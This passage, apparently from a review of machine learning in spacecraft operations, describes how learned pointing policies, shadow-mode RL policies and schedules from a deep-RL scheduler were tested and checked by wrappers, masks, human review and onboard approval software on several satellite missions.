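Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, trained a vision network on board another CubeSat to find the Moon in thermal images. Conventional software then converted the Moon's position in the image into a command to turn towards it.

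The early attempts swung past the Moon. One cause was a setting that doubled every correction. If the Moon was 10 pixels left of centre, the satellite aimed 20 pixels to the left, which put the Moon 10 pixels to the right. The next correction sent it back. The images were also several seconds old by the time the software used them, which can make such swings grow. On January 9, 2026, the commanded aim point was more than 2,300 pixels from the centre of an image 640 pixels wide. After the team halved each correction instead of doubling it and used fresher images, the final error on January 30 was 1.2 pixels.

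The satellite had general protections. It would enter safe mode if battery voltage or certain temperatures crossed a threshold, and a hardware timer would restart the flight computer if its software froze. The experiment's computer also usually had power for less than an hour at a time. Lupu and colleagues describe no check on the pointing commands themselves, though a simple one could have rejected an aim point outside the image.

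The swings did not endanger the satellite, partly because its antennas work in almost any orientation. On an imaging mission, similar swings would have spoiled the pictures without exceeding a battery or wheel limit, so most of the wrappers tested in simulation would not have intervened.

This may be the same satellite that AFRL used, since three engineers worked on both papers and the hardware descriptions are similar. If so, its safe mode and other protections were also in place while AFRL's network ran and the guardrails had no authority.

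### A policy in shadow mode

Whitney and Melville tested a learned policy without giving it any command authority. It ran on LIME, another organisation's CubeSat, in a container isolated from the flight software. The policy received data from the satellite and recorded whether it would charge, desaturate or drift (cancel any queued tasks).

Whitney and Melville recommend plotting a policy's choices across a grid of battery charges and wheel speeds before relying on it, so that an operator can see whether it charges the battery when it is low. Their first policy's choices looked random, even when the battery was nearly empty. They made the simulation harder by reducing the battery's capacity and the wheels' top speed, then retrained. The new policy selected drift almost regardless of its inputs.

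The reward depended only on survival, which may be part of the problem. A simulated satellite that usually survives while drifting earns nearly the full reward, so changing the policy during training could add little. With command authority, this policy would have depended on a wrapper for almost all deliberate charging, as the greedy policy did in the 90-orbit tests.

After launch, the team discovered that some data, including the wheel speeds, were reaching the policy in the wrong columns, and that some units differed from those in training. Errors like these can also disable a wrapper. If a wheel-speed reading of 60% arrives in the battery column, a wrapper could allow imaging while the battery is at 15%. The team rewrote the software to find each quantity by name instead of by position, and began adding automatic unit checks.

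The satellite could also send down only limited data, so at first they kept the policy's choices and dropped most of the telemetry. That made it difficult to match each choice to the situation that produced it. They restored the missing fields after receiving a larger downlink allowance. Any shadow-mode test needs both choices and telemetry, since a list of objections is of little use without the states that caused them.

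Whitney and Melville plan to increase the policy's authority in two steps. At first it would only recommend actions, and a person would approve each one. Later, operators would let it carry out certain types of action by itself, perhaps starting with charging while they still approved desaturation. Neither step had taken place when they published in 2025, so there was no data on overrides or lost images.

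### Schedules that people check before upload

NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, launched in September 2025, studies the thin cloud of hydrogen around the Earth from an orbit around the L1 point, between the Earth and the Sun. According to *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory*, a learned scheduler has been the mission's default since launch. The scheduler has far more responsibility than the policies in the CubeSat tests, but it runs on the ground and plans weeks ahead, so people have time to check the whole schedule before the spacecraft receives it.

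The scheduler works with activity blocks, which are short sequences of images. Engineers check each block in advance against the instrument's rules. For example, there must be 30 seconds between images with different filters, and ten minutes between images of different targets so that the spacecraft can turn and settle. The rest of the process is as follows:

1. The policy adds one block at a time. Before each choice, a mask removes any block that would break a power or temperature rule, or overlap with time reserved for communications or manoeuvres. It typically removes about 90% of the options.
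2. The trained policy produces 50 complete schedules. Software discards any that break a rule and selects the one with the best expected scientific result.
3. The mission operations team and the science operations team each check the selected schedule independently.
4. The mission uploads it to the spacecraft.

Using blocks also makes review easier. People can approve the library of blocks once, then check only whether each new sequence obeys the rules for the whole spacecraft. One rule requires the spacecraft to spend at least eight continuous hours in every 24 at an angle to the Sun that lets the battery recover.

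In the designers' experiments, 99% of schedules obeyed every rule. The others left out required observations but never broke a power or temperature rule. Those rules protect the spacecraft only as far as they are accurate, and they came from models built before launch. If the rules change, engineers can update the mask and retrain the policy in about six hours. They did this in a rehearsal before launch, when a planned manoeuvre moved by three days and the science team had twelve hours to produce a new schedule.

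The scheduler also outperformed three simple heuristics. Its tasks include choosing stars for calibrating the instrument, and the designers scored each schedule by the expected calibration error. The learned schedule's expected error was 4% lower than the best heuristic's over one month and 25% lower over two. It also used less time on calibration stars, which left more time for observing the Earth.

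All of these schedules had to obey the same rules, so the comparison does not show how much science the rules prevented. To measure that, the designers could relax one rule slightly, retrain and compare the two schedules, without risk to the spacecraft. They could not remove the safeguards entirely, because a policy trained without blocks or a mask never found an acceptable schedule in the same amount of training.

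### Commands that need approval on board

Two other projects put the check on the satellite itself. Shield AI (2026) announced in August that its Hivemind software had run on a satellite operated by NOVI Space, which led a constellation with five virtual satellites. Hivemind balanced imaging against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health, and Sedaro's SAFE software approved its commands. The satellite carried out 189 approved commands in 24 hours.

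SAFE uses an onboard model to predict the effects of a decision before the satellite acts on it, much like an implicit monitor. The announcement also mentions verification by NOVI's operators, so it is unclear how much of the approval was automatic. The announcement does not specify whether Hivemind's decisions came from a learned policy.

The 189 commands alone aren't enough to calculate how often SAFE intervened, because Shield AI doesn't report how many commands it rejected. The activation rate would be zero if SAFE rejected none and 50% if it rejected another 189. Lu and colleagues point out that intervention frequency matters when comparing such systems. Shield AI also gives no comparison of images taken with and without SAFE.

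The European Space Agency's planned OPS-SAT VOLT mission will combine optical and quantum communications with hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths at once. Craft Prospect, which leads the mission, and its partner GMV are developing a reinforcement learning planner for it. They intend to include a separate onboard supervisor that checks the planner's output in real time and is simple enough to verify.
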